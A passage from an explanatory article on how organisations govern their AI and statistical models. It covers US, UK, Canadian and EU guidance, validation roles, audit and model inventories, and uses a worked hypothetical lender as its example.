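# Internal governance of AI models in organisations that use them: roles, inventories, validation and monitoring

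## What internal model governance is and where its rules come from

Internal model governance is how an organisation keeps its models sound. It covers who is responsible for each model, how the organisation keeps track of the models it has, who tests them besides the people who built them, and who monitors them in use. Banks usually call it model risk management. A *model* here is a method that uses statistical or similar techniques, including machine learning, to turn input data into an estimate, score or other output. Examples include a regression that scores loan applicants and a neural network that flags suspicious card payments. The organisation that uses a model in its own decisions is the *deployer*, whether it built the model or bought it.

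Most of the vocabulary comes from American bank supervision, particularly the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance divides a model into three components: one that takes in data and assumptions, one that processes them into estimates, and one that turns the estimates into information a business can use. Governance therefore covers the data feed and the screen on which a loan officer reads the score, as well as the middle component, which data scientists tend to think of as "the model". A mistake in the feed or the screen can do as much damage as a bad coefficient.

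A hypothetical consumer lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year and uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default, meaning failure to repay as agreed. The lender approves 60% of the applications, or 120,000 loans averaging $8,000 each, so the model influences $960 million of new lending a year.

### A faulty model and a misused one

*Model risk* is the chance of harm or loss because a model is wrong or because a sound model is misused. The 2011 guidance treats these as separate sources of risk, and they need different defences.

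A model can be wrong because of an error anywhere between design and installation, such as an unsuitable sample, a shortcut in the calculation, a coding slip or bad input data. Suppose the lender's model understates the probability of default by one percentage point across all approved loans. The lender then gets 1,200 more defaults a year than it planned for (120,000 × 0.01). It originally lent $9.6 million on those loans and will recover some of it. The error is harder to see if the model overstates risk, because the lender turns away people who would have repaid, and loans it never made don't appear in its loss figures.

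A model can be misused even when it contains no error. Suppose the developers built the model only to rank applicants, and the lender approves the safest 60%. If every predicted probability were halved, the ranking would stay the same and the same 120,000 people would get loans, so the model would be as good as before for its original purpose. But if the finance department then used those probabilities to forecast losses, its forecast would be half the true figure, even though nobody had changed the code. The Federal Reserve and OCC drew the same distinction when they noted that accuracy matters for models that forecast values, while discriminatory power (the ability to tell good risks from bad) matters for models that rank.

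A bank can misuse a model on purpose by applying it to a new product or market, such as scoring small businesses with a model built on household data. It can also misuse a model without noticing when customers or market conditions change, for example if a recession changes who applies for loans.

Testing a model before release is a reasonable defence against faults but a weak one against misuse, which often starts later and among people who never read the test results. Preventing misuse requires a written statement of what the model is for and someone with the authority to enforce it. Users cannot prevent misuse on their own. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them, and may conclude that model risk is low simply because the results look favourable. The agencies therefore made *effective challenge* their guiding principle, meaning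 critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Risk also builds up across models. If the lender's default and fraud models use the same credit-bureau file, one corrupted field damages both at once. A review that assesses each model separately may rate each risk as moderate and miss the larger combined risk.

### The model lifecycle

Governance covers the five stages of a model's life: design, review, release, monitoring and retirement. The list follows *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), with plainer names for the last few stages.

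In design, the lender states what the model is for, gathers past loans and their outcomes, and builds and documents the model. In review, someone who did not help build the model tests whether it is sound and fits that purpose, and an approver then allows, restricts or refuses its use. At release, the lender moves the model into the live system and has to check that the incoming data match the data used in development. In monitoring, the lender compares predictions with what borrowers later do and looks for *drift*, a change after release in the input data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. At retirement, the lender takes the model out of use.

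At the last stage, when a model is retired, OSFI expects institutions to keep it and its documents for a set period, as a benchmark or fallback, and to watch for effects downstream. If the lender's collections team has been sorting overdue accounts by the old score without others knowing, it will learn of the retirement only when the score is no longer available.

In practice, models do not move through the lifecycle stages in order. A breach found in monitoring sends a model back to review, and some models continually re-estimate their own parameters, so their design stage never quite ends. When Canadian institutions objected that the draft guideline left no room for such models, OSFI removed the draft's references to a circular lifecycle. It also let each institution set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has changed materially.

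### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American supervisors wrote about models well before 2011. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and a bulletin on model validation in 2000. The 2011 document, which bankers know as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number, went beyond validation to cover model development and use, policies, and the duties of boards and managers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

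The guidance became the common template. Canada's guideline repeats its three-part description of a model, and the British definition follows it almost word for word except on the model's output. In the United States, the guidance also carried more weight in practice than its legal status suggested. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, it led to large spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and there were complaints that it was applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at small banks. By 2025 the OCC felt it necessary to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model annually.

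On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, but drops much of the detail. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), another law firm's comparison, notes that the guidance no longer includes the review of each model at least once a year, the annual approval of policies by the board or its delegates, or the suggestions for tying validators' pay to the quality of their work.

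The 2026 definitions are also narrower. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and the agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The lender's default model qualifies under both definitions. Model risk now covers only "adverse financial consequences", whereas in 2011 it covered "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. Wrongly refusing an applicant harms the applicant, but under the 2026 wording it counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs the lender money. That definition would miss most of what matters in a hospital or a benefits office, which is a good reason to keep the broader one.

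SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, it contained no such statement and tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations", so banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For people inside American banks, the practical change is probably in how they justify a test. Saying that the regulator expects it every year is now a much weaker argument, so they have to explain what could go wrong without it.

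The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually numerous or complex. The example lender is far below that threshold. Its loan book would stay under $5 billion even if every loan ran for five years and nobody repaid anything before the end. If the lender is not a bank, the guidance does not address it at all. A lender like this one borrows the methods because they are the best developed available.

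SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions through tools or other software) because, the agencies say, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning. Banks have to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems through their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

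### The United Kingdom and Canada

Supervisors in Britain and Canada set different boundaries. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually cited as SS1/23. The Canadian text is Guideline E-23.

| | SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve and others) | SS1/23 (PRA) | E-23 (OSFI) |
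|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models for regulatory capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, insurers included |
| Output that makes a method a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | "Results", with no limit to numbers |
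| Generative AI | Excluded | No exemption in the definition | Not exempt; treatment depends on the risk rating |

In Britain, SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital (the cushion they must hold against losses) with their own models. For those banks, the principles cover all models, including bought ones. This scope looks odd as a matter of risk, because a bank without that permission is left out however many models it runs. The PRA had originally proposed to cover all firms. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to the consultation, explains that the regulator narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which small firms would get a simpler regime. Covered firms must assess themselves against the principles at least annually and share the findings with their boards. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), an amendment of April 2026,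 adds that these expectations are not conditions for getting permission to use internal models.

The PRA deliberately widened the American definition of a model to include qualitative outputs. When several firms asked why, the PRA answered that it wanted to cover recommendation systems and other machine learning whose output is not a number. A definition based on "quantitative estimates" would arguably exclude a system that picks which product to show a customer, even if its arithmetic were identical to that of a credit score.

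Canada's guideline, E-23, has the widest scope. The 2017 version covered only deposit-takers, while the new one adds insurers and names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. When institutions complained that the definition was too broad, the regulator, OSFI, replied that it had kept it broad on purpose. OSFI also gave no blanket exemption from the requirements for high-risk models to low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. It told institutions to rate each use by its context and said its principles are the same for every type of algorithm. From May 2027, a bank operating in both Canada and the United States could therefore have a chatbot that is covered by model risk guidance in Toronto but not in New York. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OSFI asks for full lifecycle governance only where the risk is more than negligible,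 and American banks still have to control the chatbot in some way.

### Rules outside finance

Three general texts matter most to deployers in other industries. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map (establish the context and the possible harms), measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any particular model. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act is law, and it requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the supplier's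 instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Deployers must also ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities.

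Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the example lender would have until December 2027 to comply if it took applications in the EU.

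## Who builds, owns, checks and approves a model

Canadian and British supervisors divide the work on a model among the people who build it, are responsible for it, check it, approve it and use it. This keeps the person who wants a model used from being the only judge of whether it is good enough.

### The five roles

The *model owner* is responsible for the model. The PRA makes the owner an individual who is accountable for the model's development, implementation and use. OSFI allows a whole unit to be the owner and gives it a lighter role, which is to coordinate development, deployment and monitoring and keep the documents in order. The PRA's approach works better in practice, because it is often unclear who should answer a question sent to a department. The PRA also expects the owner to make sure the model has the right risk rating, validators get the information they need, and the model's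 entry in the *model inventory*, the firm's record of its models, stays accurate.

The *developer* designs, builds, tests and documents the model to the firm's standards. The *user* relies on its output to make business decisions. SS1/23 requires users to keep to the model's intended purpose and take its known limitations into account.

The *validator* impartially assesses whether the model is sound for a particular use and makes a recommendation. The *approver*, often a committee, makes the decision. OSFI divides that decision into whether the model is fit to enter or stay in use and whether its risk rating and estimated remaining risk are right. An approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them or if the people involved can justify the use. The PRA adds a duty that firms easily forget, which is to ensure that the validator's recommended repairs are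 made.

OSFI and the PRA leave the signatures to each firm. The example lender, which employs five data scientists, could assign the roles for its default model like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they decide | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of consumer lending | What the model is for; when to ask for changes or withdrawal | Statement of purpose and inventory entry |
| Developer | Two data scientists | Data, method and variables | Development document and test results |
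| Validator | A third data scientist, with no part in the build | How serious each weakness is; what to recommend | Review report |
| Approver | Credit risk committee, chaired by the chief risk officer | Whether to allow, restrict or refuse use | Approval, with any conditions |
| User | Underwriting manager | How staff apply the scores to applications | Acknowledgement of permitted uses and known limits |

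The head of consumer lending is a better owner for a model that scores loan applicants than the head of data science, because the head of lending sets the volume of lending, answers for the losses and can stop using the score immediately. Many firms would choose the head of data science, who knows the model best but usually lacks those powers and responsibilities. If the finance department wants to use the model's probabilities in its loss forecast, it becomes a second user and needs separate permission. Whoever reviews that request should notice that the developers built the model only to rank applicants.

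The PRA and OSFI both allow a model's owner to be its developer or user as well. The PRA bars validators from taking part in development or having a stake in approval, and it wants the validation function to be independent of owners too. In its rule on review, OSFI mentions only independence from development. A colleague of the owner who took no part in development would therefore satisfy that rule, although OSFI separately asks for "appropriate independence and objectivity".

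Neither text expressly stops an approver from holding another role. An owner who also approved the model could overrule the validator, so the lender should keep the head of consumer lending out of the vote. A validator who also approves is less of a danger, but that person would have to review the model again a year later and admit any mistake in the first approval.

### Where the data science team sits

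Banks and many other companies arrange these roles in *three lines*. Business units are the first line and own the risks they take. The second line is a risk function that supports and challenges the business units. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. According to the PRA, large firms often have a model risk team in the risk or compliance department, sometimes separate from the validators, that writes the rules and runs the controls.

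A data science team that builds models belongs to the first line, even if its members see themselves as neutral technicians, because it has deadlines, internal customers and a wish to see its work used. A validator does second-line work. Organisation charts often blur this distinction. Some lenders place their credit modellers under the chief risk officer, so the second line builds the models it is supposed to challenge, and the developer and validator share a boss.

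In a small firm, it makes more sense to assign the line by task. One of the lender's data scientists might build a fraud model in March (first line) and review the default model in June (second line). This works if the two models are separate and everybody knows which job the person is doing. It doesn't work if the fraud model takes the default score as an input, because the reviewer then has a reason to want the default model approved.

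### Effective challenge, and review without it

The Federal Reserve and OCC list expertise, independence and standing as the three conditions for effective challenge. A single flaw in the lender's default model shows why a review needs all three.

Suppose the lender defines default as failure to repay within 12 months of the loan, and 5% of borrowers default, spread evenly over that period. To get more data, the developers include loans that are only six months old and count those still paying as good. Those loans show a default rate of 2.5%. If they make up half the sample, the sample's default rate is 3.75%, and a model trained on it will understate the probability of default by 1.25 percentage points on average. Across 120,000 approved loans, that means 1,500 defaults the lender did not plan for.

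Suppose a compliance manager reviews the model and is independent and senior enough to block the launch, but has no modelling expertise. The manager confirms that the document has a section on data, that the developers ran their tests and that the results passed, and then approves the model. The tests passed because the developers drew the test data from the same sample they used to build the model, so the predictions and the recorded outcomes are wrong by the same amount.

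Suppose the reviewer is not independent. A data scientist reviews the model and spots the young loans within an hour, but works for the head of data science, who has promised to launch by the end of June. The reviewer records the problem as "low severity, revisit at next rebuild". A trading unit put similar time pressure on JPMorgan's model reviewers in 2012.

A reviewer may lack the authority to block a model. For example, an outside consultant finds a flaw in a lender's model, rates it as serious and recommends rejecting the model. The report goes to a shared folder. The lender's policy treats reviews as advice, so the head of consumer lending launches the model on schedule.

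The last case is the hardest to detect afterwards, because the file contains a rigorous and honest review. The PRA's remedy is to give validators access to the board or its committees, and to give the control functions enough authority to restrict a model or approve it only with conditions. A firm can also count how many reviews led to a change. If 20 reviews in a row changed nothing, the firm should check whether the reviewers can get anything changed, although the developers may be exceptionally good.

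### How separate a validator needs to be

In SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. The PRA expects the banks it covers to prove validators' independence by giving them separate reporting lines from developers and owners. OSFI requires an independent review by internal reviewers or "objective third parties", but does not prescribe reporting lines.

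There are good arguments for the American position. Validators who work far from the developers can miss relevant knowledge. The people who know that the lender changed its collections policy in 2024, and that defaults before and after are not comparable, probably work near the developers. The PRA itself wants validators who are familiar with the business that uses the model. A separate department is also expensive, and it can be fully independent yet check only that documents have the right headings.

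The argument for separation is mostly about incentives. Suppose the reviewer in the June example gets a $10,000 bonus if the model launches on time. Reporting the flaw delays the launch and forfeits the bonus. Keeping quiet is costly only if someone later finds the flaw and traces it to the review. Write *B* for the bonus, *p* for the chance of being found out and *C* for the personal cost if that happens. For a reviewer who cares only about money, silence pays whenever

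*B* > *p* × *C*.

A 20% chance of a $30,000 cost gives an expected penalty of $6,000, so the reviewer gains financially by staying silent. The lender is about to make 1,500 unplanned bad loans worth $12 million at the outset. Most reviewers also care about being right, so the formula overstates the temptation. The firm can most easily change *B*, which falls to zero if the bonus no longer depends on the launch.

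A shared manager can have the same effect even without a bonus, because the person who promised the launch date also writes the reviewer's appraisal. Firms can also overcorrect by paying validators by the number of problems they find, which will produce long lists of trivial ones. It is better to judge validators on whether their findings held up.

The two sides are closer than these positions suggest. The Federal Reserve and OCC still list independence as a condition of effective challenge and warn about misaligned incentives between development and validation groups. The PRA sets an expectation about reporting lines, but it also describes other routes to impartiality, such as having an independent party review the validator's test results. They disagree about whether a supervisor should insist on a visible organisational structure.

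For models with large consequences, the PRA's approach looks safer. Rigour is what matters, but an expert needs several days to judge it, while a board member can check who reports to whom in a few minutes. A firm that relies on rigour alone still needs someone who can recognise it and has no interest in the launch.

### Independence in a team of five

The example lender cannot justify a separate validation department. If it needs eight reviews a year and each takes 15 working days, the total is 120 days, a little over half of one person's working year. A full-time validator would be idle much of the time and, working alone, would gradually know less about how the others build models.

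Rotating the reviewer role is the cheapest alternative. In a team of five, two data scientists build each model and one of the other three reviews it, and nobody's bonus depends on when the model launches. During the 15-day review, the reviewer reports to the chief risk officer, who receives the review directly and writes the part of the reviewer's appraisal that covers it. The head of data science may correct factual errors in the draft review but may not change a severity rating.

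Rotation has two weaknesses. Reviewers may go easy on each other because they know that the colleague whose model they are criticising will soon review theirs. They also share habits, so if all five learned to build samples from the same code library, all five may overlook the young loans.

To help with both, the lender could hire an outside specialist once a year to examine its most consequential model and recheck one or two of the internal reviews. This is roughly the PRA's alternative, in which an independent party reviews the test results. The chief risk officer should choose and pay the specialist, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the head of data science is not much more independent than an employee. The Federal Reserve and OCC say that a bank using outside help still has to oversee it and fit it into the rest of its model risk work. If the lender belonged to a larger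 group, it could borrow a reviewer from a sister company instead.

These arrangements suit a firm of this size, but they would be hard to defend at a bank with 300 models, where the chief risk officer could not read every review.

### A named senior manager

British practice adds a person who answers for the whole framework. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must submit certain executives for the regulators' approval and give each a written statement of responsibilities. The regulators can act against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The PRA expects each covered bank to choose the most senior individual responsible for the risks its models create, and to include responsibility for model risk management in that person's statement.

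The responsible senior manager has to assign the roles, make sure that independent validation and effective challenge take place, read the validation and audit reports, find enough staff and money, and step in when the bank's total model risk exceeds the board's limit. This does not require understanding every model. When a bank's self-assessment finds shortcomings, the senior manager also has to make sure that there is a repair plan and that each action in it has an owner. The PRA made clear that owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models. It also allows a bank to name more than one senior manager, which somewhat weakens the idea of making one person accountable.

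The UK has so far extended this regime to AI without writing new rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the position of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, as "no new AI rules", with existing ones such as the senior managers regime applying. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It is less clear what a senior manager must do to meet those obligations. The FCA had published examples of good and poor practice that October in *AI in financial services* (2026), but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

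An organisation can also name an accountable executive instead of having a person check every decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. The lender receives about 800 applications per working day, so eight loan officers would have to examine 100 each, and after a few weeks they would probably be clicking "agree" without much thought. The executive who decided to rely on the score is therefore a better person to hold accountable than the officer who clicked.

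### How firms divide accountability

In their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms who was accountable for their use of AI. Of the firms already using AI, 84% had at least one person accountable for their AI framework. Firms using or planning to use AI could name several groups as accountable for individual uses and their outputs; 72% named executives, 64% developers and data science teams, and 57% business users.

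Those shares add up to 193%, so the average firm named about two of the three groups. Even if every firm named at least one group, 93 percentage points are left over, and each firm can account for at most two extra answers, so at least 46% of firms must have named two or more groups. According to the survey's own summary, which counted individual persons and bodies, most firms had three or more.

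The PRA holds developers accountable for research, development, testing and documentation. Of the surveyed firms, 64% also hold them accountable for uses and outputs, over which a developer may have little control after release.

Later figures suggest that firms find it easier to write policies than to carry them out. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the 105 firms that completed the regulators' full 2026 survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. The surveys do not show whether split accountability causes such gaps.

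### What internal audit does

The Federal Reserve and OCC say that internal audit evaluates whether the firm's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, and that it would generally not repeat development or validation. An auditor who rebuilt the default model would be acting as a second validator, leaving nobody to check the validators' work.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, mostly from Google, sets out the best-known early procedure for auditing AI from inside a company. The paper uses "internal audit" in a slightly different sense, to mean employees examining a system before launch, with testing that a bank would call validation. Its five stages are still a good outline for the third line, though their contents need to change.

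1. **Scoping.** Raji and colleagues had auditors compare the intended use with the company's principles and consider whom it might harm. The lender's auditor picks the default model and lists what the lender's own policy requires for it.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor finds out who took part and interviews them. The table of roles is the starting point, and the interviews may reveal that the underwriting manager never saw the model's list of limitations.
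3. **Collecting documents.** The auditor gathers the statement of purpose, the review report, the approval and the monitoring results. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** Raji and colleagues attacked the system with difficult inputs and ranked the risks by likelihood and severity. A third-line auditor tests the controls instead, for example by checking that the version in use is the version the committee approved, and that problems marked as "fixed" really are.
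5. **Reflection.** The auditor compares the results with the policy, agrees on repairs and dates, and reports to the board.

A sample is usually enough for the fourth stage. If the lender has wrongly marked 10% of its past findings as fixed, an auditor who picks 20 of them at random has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of the errors (1 − 0.9²⁰). With a sample of ten, the chance drops to 65%.

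More recent proposals extend the audit from a single system to the arrangements around it. Some writers on AI auditing distinguish audits of a model, of its effects on people, and of the company's governance. Most items on the PRA's 2023 list concern governance. Under it, auditors should verify that policies are complete enough to catch model risks, that controls and validation are adequate for those risks, and that owners and control staff follow the rules. They should also check that validators have the experience, standing and incentives to give an unbiased opinion. An auditor who checked this would have found the June reviewer's bonus, which no test of the default model could reveal.

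If the lender has no internal auditor, its board could hire an outside firm every year or two. Either way, the auditor has to report to the board and not to the chief risk officer, because the chief risk officer commissions the reviews and chairs the approval committee, and those decisions need checking too.

### If everyone is responsible

Critics object that the three lines spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it, a complaint Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya set out in 2018. The developer is less careful because a validator will check the model, the validator is less careful because audit comes later, and the auditor assumes that two groups of specialists have already examined it.

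Suppose one careful checker catches 70% of serious faults and lets 30% through. Three such checkers working independently would let through only 2.7% (0.3³). But if each relies on the others and catches only 30%, then 34% get through (0.7³), which is more than the one careful checker would miss. Real checkers are also not independent, because the second line often sees only what the first line shows it. A fault missing from the development document can therefore pass every later check.

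Defenders reply that each line has a different task. The developer is responsible for the sample, the validator for the opinion on it, and the committee for the decision to go ahead. On that view, the surveyed firms with three or more accountable parties may be doing what they should. We can't tell from the figures, because a firm where each person is responsible for a separate decision gives the same survey response as one where three people are vaguely responsible for everything.

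The reply works only if the firm has actually divided the tasks, and even the PRA's text is inconsistent on this point. One passage says that firms should clearly define who monitors a model's performance. Another says that users, owners and validators "share the responsibility" for monitoring. If a firm copied the second passage into its policy, three people could each reasonably expect one of the others to look at the June figures.

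There is also little evidence on whether the three lines reduce risk, although they are common, especially in finance. Research on internal audit alone is slightly more encouraging. In 2020, Carcello and colleagues compared audited and unaudited units within the same companies and found that managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. However, an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

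The lender can at least remove the ambiguity by writing down one responsible person and a deputy for every recurring task and decision. The record should show who reads the monthly default figures, who may switch the model off on a Saturday and who tells the underwriters. If two people share responsibility for a task, the lender should plan as though neither will do it. Other people can still contribute and object.

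## The model inventory and risk ratings

An organisation can give a model an owner and a validator only if it knows that the model exists. Whether it knows depends on what it counts as a model and how thoroughly it searches. The inventory also records each model's *risk rating*, which determines how much testing and oversight the model receives, so a wrong entry can lead to a superficial review or none at all.

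### What counts as a model

Suppose the example lender uses four tools besides its default model. A spreadsheet works out whether an applicant can afford the repayments, assuming that living costs take 35% of income. A rule engine applies 400 rules that underwriters wrote, which reject some applications and send others to a loan officer. The lender buys a credit score from a credit bureau. A text summariser built on a large language model condenses each applicant's documents into a paragraph for the loan officer.

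The American, British and Canadian definitions would treat these tools differently:

| Tool | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Out, as simple arithmetic | Probably out, but needs documented controls | Arguably in, because of the 35% assumption |
| Rule engine | Out, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules | Not automatically a model; the firm should consider similar controls if the rules are complex and material | In, because the definition includes judgmental assumptions |
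| Bought credit score | In | In | In |
| Text summariser | Out, as generative AI | In, because output can be qualitative | In; the risk rating decides how much work follows |

Excluding the spreadsheet can leave a faulty assumption undetected. For an applicant who earns $4,000 a month, the formula allows $1,400 for living costs. If similar households spend 45% of their income, or $1,800, the formula overstates what the applicant has left by $400 a month, and it repeats the error on every application. The PRA wants firms to test all quantitative methods for correct implementation, but to check the underlying assumptions only for models. A tester who follows that division would check that the spreadsheet multiplies income by 0.35, but not whether 0.35 is the right figure.

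Under the American definition, whether the rule engine is a model depends on where its rules came from. Suppose one rule rejects applicants with more than three credit enquiries in six months. If an analyst chose that threshold by studying past defaults, the rule rests on statistical theory and the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. If an underwriter chose the same threshold from experience, the rule falls outside the definition, although it rejects the same people. Simple rules can do great harm, as Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme did, so the British compromise of considering complexity and consequences is more sensible than considering a rule's origins.

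All three definitions include the credit score, but a firm can still overlook models it has bought. The lender's payment software might contain a fraud score that nobody in the data science team has heard of. An American bank could follow SR 26-2 and still leave the summariser out of its inventory, even though the tool omits the sentence saying an applicant's job ends in March. The Federal Reserve and OCC would still expect the bank to control the summariser in some way.

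The lender can avoid most of these arguments by separating the decision to record a tool from the decision to govern it fully. It could record anything whose output affects a decision about a customer or a figure in its accounts, and then decide how much testing each tool needs. A large bank with tens of thousands of spreadsheets would need a narrower rule. It could leave out formulas that only add up known quantities and record those that rely on an assumption that might be wrong.

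### Finding the models

OSFI expects institutions to survey the whole organisation periodically to find new models and update the status of existing ones. The survey should ask about decisions, because many people who use models don't call them that. A collections manager who says they don't use any models may still answer "yes" to "Do you use a score or formula to decide which customers to call first?"

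Surveys rely on people's memory and candour, so the firm should also check its deployment logs and procurement records. Deployment logs show which programs run on the firm's servers and which other systems call them. They can reveal a forgotten model that still runs every night, but not a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop or a service that a supplier hosts. Procurement records, including expense claims, reveal purchased tools, but not free ones or AI features that a supplier adds to software the firm already has.

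A code scan searches the firm's code for machine-learning libraries, saved model files and calls to outside AI services. It tends to produce many false alarms, such as abandoned experiments and training exercises. To find out whether anyone uses the code, somebody has to check each result against the deployment logs and sometimes ask the person who wrote it.

OSFI then expects the institution to assess each model's risk, give it a provisional rating and add it to the inventory if the risk is more than negligible.

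### Estimating how many are missing

Two searches can give an estimate of how many models neither has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose a survey finds 80 models, a search of logs and purchases finds 60, and 40 appear in both lists. The firm has found 100 different models (80 + 60 − 40). The second search found 40 of the 80 models in the first list, or half. If it also found half of all the models in the firm, its 60 models are half of the total, which must be 120. In general,

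*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *N* is the total number of models, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each search, and *m* is the number found by both. Here *N* ≈ 80 × 60 / 40 = 120, so about 20 models remain unfound.

The estimate is rough even if everything goes well. The usual 95% confidence interval for these figures is about 105 to 134 models, so about 5 to 34 are missing.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a model's chance of turning up in the second search doesn't depend on whether the first one found it. In practice, both searches often find the same conspicuous models, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the firm has 120 models that either search could find and another 50 on laptops that neither could. The searches would still find 80 and 60 models, with 40 in common, and the estimate would still be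 120, when the true total is 170. It is safest to treat "about 20 missing" as a minimum if both searches tend to miss the same models.

The estimate will be too high if the two searches tend to find different kinds of model. A code scan mostly finds models the firm built, while procurement records mostly list models it bought. If the lists of 80 and 60 shared only 10 models, the formula would give 480, which is probably far too high. Poor record-keeping also inflates the estimate. If the firm failed to recognise 8 of the 40 shared models because the two lists used different names, the overlap would fall to 32 and the estimate would rise to 150.

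A firm can check the estimate by choosing a few departments at random and searching them exhaustively. If inspectors find 24 models there and 18 are in the inventory, coverage in those departments is 75%. This is slower, but it doesn't need two independent searches. The example lender, with five data scientists and perhaps a dozen models, should skip the formula and talk to every team.

### What an entry contains

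In an appendix to E-23, OSFI lists six facts that institutions should keep about every identified model and eleven more for models with non-negligible risk. The lender's entry for its default model might look like this:

| Field | Lender's entry |
|---|---|
| **Every identified model** | |
| Model ID | CR-014 |
| Name, key features and use | Consumer default model; a regression that ranks loan applicants by risk |
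| Risk rating | High |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Developer | Two named data scientists |
| Origin | Built internally |
| **Models with non-negligible risk** | |
| Version | 3.2 |
| Date of release | 1 September 2026 |
| Reviewer | A third named data scientist |
| Approver | Credit risk committee |
| Dependencies | Needs the credit-bureau feed; supplies the underwriting screen and the collections queue |
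| Data sources | Past loans with at least 12 months of history; application forms; credit-bureau file |
| Approved uses | Ranking applicants for consumer loans |
| Limitations | Not approved for forecasting losses; not tested on small businesses |
| Most recent review | 14 August 2026 |
| Monitoring status | Within limits; no exceptions |
| Next review | August 2027 |

Britain's PRA usefully adds that the inventory should compare a model's intended use with its actual use, show which repairs are still outstanding after validation, and record the model's *operating boundaries*, the range of data used to estimate it. If the lender built its model on loans of up to $20,000, an application for $35,000 is outside those boundaries, and its score is partly guesswork. Recording the boundaries lets the lender count how many such applications arrive each month.

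The Federal Reserve and OCC ask only for enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. That flexibility suits a firm with ten models, but in a firm with several hundred, each department would probably choose different fields, making the entries hard to compare.

The dependencies field is the hardest to fill in and also the easiest to neglect, because developers know what goes into a model but often don't know who uses its output. The entry for the lender's default score now shows that the collections team has been using it to sort overdue accounts. This use is not on the approved list, so the model's owner has to seek permission for it or stop it.

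### Keeping entries current

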